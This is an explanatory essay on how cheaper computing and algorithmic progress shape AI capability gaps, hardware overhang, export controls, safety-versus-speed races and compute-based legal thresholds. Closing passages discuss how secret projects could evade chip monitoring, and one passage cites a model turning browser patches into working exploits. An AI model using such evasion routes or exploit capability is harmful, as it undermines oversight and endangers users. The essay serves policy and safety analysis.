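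*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with computing power, more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm. In the paper's example, a software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes will eventually find the cheaper model good enough, while one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will always get more from the expensive model.

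That second difference could be large. Whitfill estimates that ten times more effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. At that rate, if the leader's spending grows 3.5× a year and the meek developer's stays fixed, the leader's advantage in task length would grow about 1.75× a year, or 16× in five years.

The threshold for general intelligence is a fixed level, so the access effect applies to it. If shared progress continues long enough, a team with a constant budget will reach it too. But a company that got there years earlier may by then have systems far above the threshold. Where rewards go only to the best, as in trading or litigation, a slight lead may be enough for that company to keep the rewards.

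### What holds the followers back

These calculations all assume that everyone gets the same improvements. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If outsiders get only half of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, or 1.7× a year instead of 3×, a tenfold fall in the cost of a fixed capability takes them 2.4 years instead of 1.5. Some leaders, such as Google, also design their own chips and probably pay less for computing than outsiders who rent the same chips.

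A team without access to secret methods has to run experiments to find its own. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations on Barnett's list, and renting them costs about $190,000 a year at October's price. If requirements keep rising as they have, the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Renting those would cost $24 million a year at the same price, which a well-funded start-up could still afford.

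Export controls make chips scarcer or more expensive for a rival country. If they triple what its developers pay for computing, and costs fall 4.5× a year, those developers reach any fixed capability about nine months later. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that, for capabilities with an upper limit, controls delay a rival but don't stop it. Barnett doubts that controls would slow a rival's algorithmic research much, since its existing chips are probably enough for current experiments. The controls may have a more lasting effect on how many copies of a system a country can run, because extra copies never stop being useful.

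### If the insight comes after the hardware

So far, teams have reached the threshold one after another as costs fell. But if hardware becomes cheap enough long before anyone finds the right algorithm, the discovery could bring many teams over the threshold at almost the same time. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which large quantities of hardware can be diverted to running powerful AI as soon as someone develops the software.

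Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the old argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010) summarizes their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* and explains how the date of the breakthrough is connected to its speed. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies. Progress will then depend on how fast they can get more chips. If software is the constraint, hardware will have kept improving while researchers looked for the missing idea, so the first system can immediately run in many copies, or much faster than a person.

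If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5× a year, the same money will buy 58 times as much after ten years and more than 3,000 times as much after 20. Someone who is pessimistic about software should therefore expect AI to arrive late but suddenly. Sandberg thought it hard to argue consistently for a late and smooth transition.

The overhang could already be large for a sufficiently good algorithm. At $2.74 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the computation in a human lifetime of learning, costs about $1.9 million. If someone published a method that learned as efficiently as a person, thousands of organisations could pay for the training run. A hundred thousand B200 chips, fewer than the largest companies have, could then run about 225,000 copies of the trained system at Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, provided they had enough memory.

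But if the discoverer kept the method secret, one team might have a great many copies. How many others followed would depend mostly on how soon they found the idea themselves. The history of simultaneous discovery suggests that this might not take long, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI took only four months to follow o1. Once a rival has the idea, cheap hardware lets it use the idea within days instead of raising billions of dollars first.

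The main objection is that companies already spend as much as they can raise and use each improvement as it comes, rather than keeping chips idle until the insight arrives. Systems therefore become gradually more capable, and the first general one will probably need a very large training run. Some computing capacity is unused, but not a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Even if they had taken over all the rest, they would have had only three to five times as much.

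This objection is stronger for training a system than for running it. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example do about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 10¹³ FLOP per token, so the same chips could produce about a million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 copies writing ten tokens per second each. More copies could therefore run in Sandberg's hardware-limited case than he thought, unless the first general system has to reason at great length. If each useful step took 100 times as many tokens, the number of copies would fall to 1,000.

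Steady investment makes it less likely that many new teams will suddenly be able to train a general system if the final step is an ordinary improvement, but not if it is an insight that cuts the computing requirement a hundredfold. The more companies spend on inefficient methods, the more hardware will be available for an efficient one.

### More teams and the race

Extra teams don't necessarily bring the date forward. If general intelligence takes the largest run anyone can afford, the richest developer sets the date, and dividing the same chips among more teams would delay it. If it takes an insight, more teams mean more searches. If each team independently has a 5% chance of finding it in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten teams and 83% with 35. But teams that read the same papers and try the same ideas are not independent, so the real difference would be smaller.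 Sandberg argued that 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten years, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

More teams may also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model developers who can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. When μ is large, capability matters more than reducing safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

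If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and there are n teams, the risk in equilibrium is:

**risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n**

Each extra team raises the risk, because a team that is unlikely to win loses little by being reckless. The model has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, they give these risks:

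| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams make the race safer only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five competitors a weak team is unlikely to win. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which counts against proposals that companies should publish their progress. But publishing could also build trust and reduce enmity, and in this model less enmity always lowers the risk.

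The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows μ or e and the model assumes that the first success ends the race. Still, the model suggests that cheap hardware could be dangerous even without increasing the number of teams. If the key method is public and everyone can afford the computing, teams will differ less in capability, and the most reckless team could win. In an expensive race with few competitors, the leader has more room to be careful.

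### What happens to legal thresholds?

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators use such a threshold as a first filter to trigger closer scrutiny, update it, and combine it with other measures.

The access effect creates two problems for regulators who use a fixed compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier, and regulators would have to raise it to exclude them. But as algorithms improve, models below the threshold can do what once required a model above it, and regulators would have to lower it to cover them.

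Defining the threshold relative to the largest training run would keep the workload steady, at perhaps 14 to 16 models a year if Kumar and Manning are right. That would suit risks that appear first at the frontier. It would be a poor way to control a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, because the threshold would rise while the computing needed for that capability fell. Epoch AI gives an example of a capability that is dangerous even when better models exist. GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

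According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains more efficiently. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency grows 3× a year, or about 15 months if it grows 6× a year.

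This problem is harder for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips, since a country could train a system in secret. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that Anthropic's low figures undermine that assumption. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures cover most of the company's models but not necessarily the strongest. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a developer using the best methods of late 2026 would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

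Even if Nesov is right, a secret project could use fewer chips by taking longer. About 8,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and after another tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, 800 could get the same result in that time. Publishing every algorithmic advance, as Plan A proposes, would give the secret project that gain sooner.
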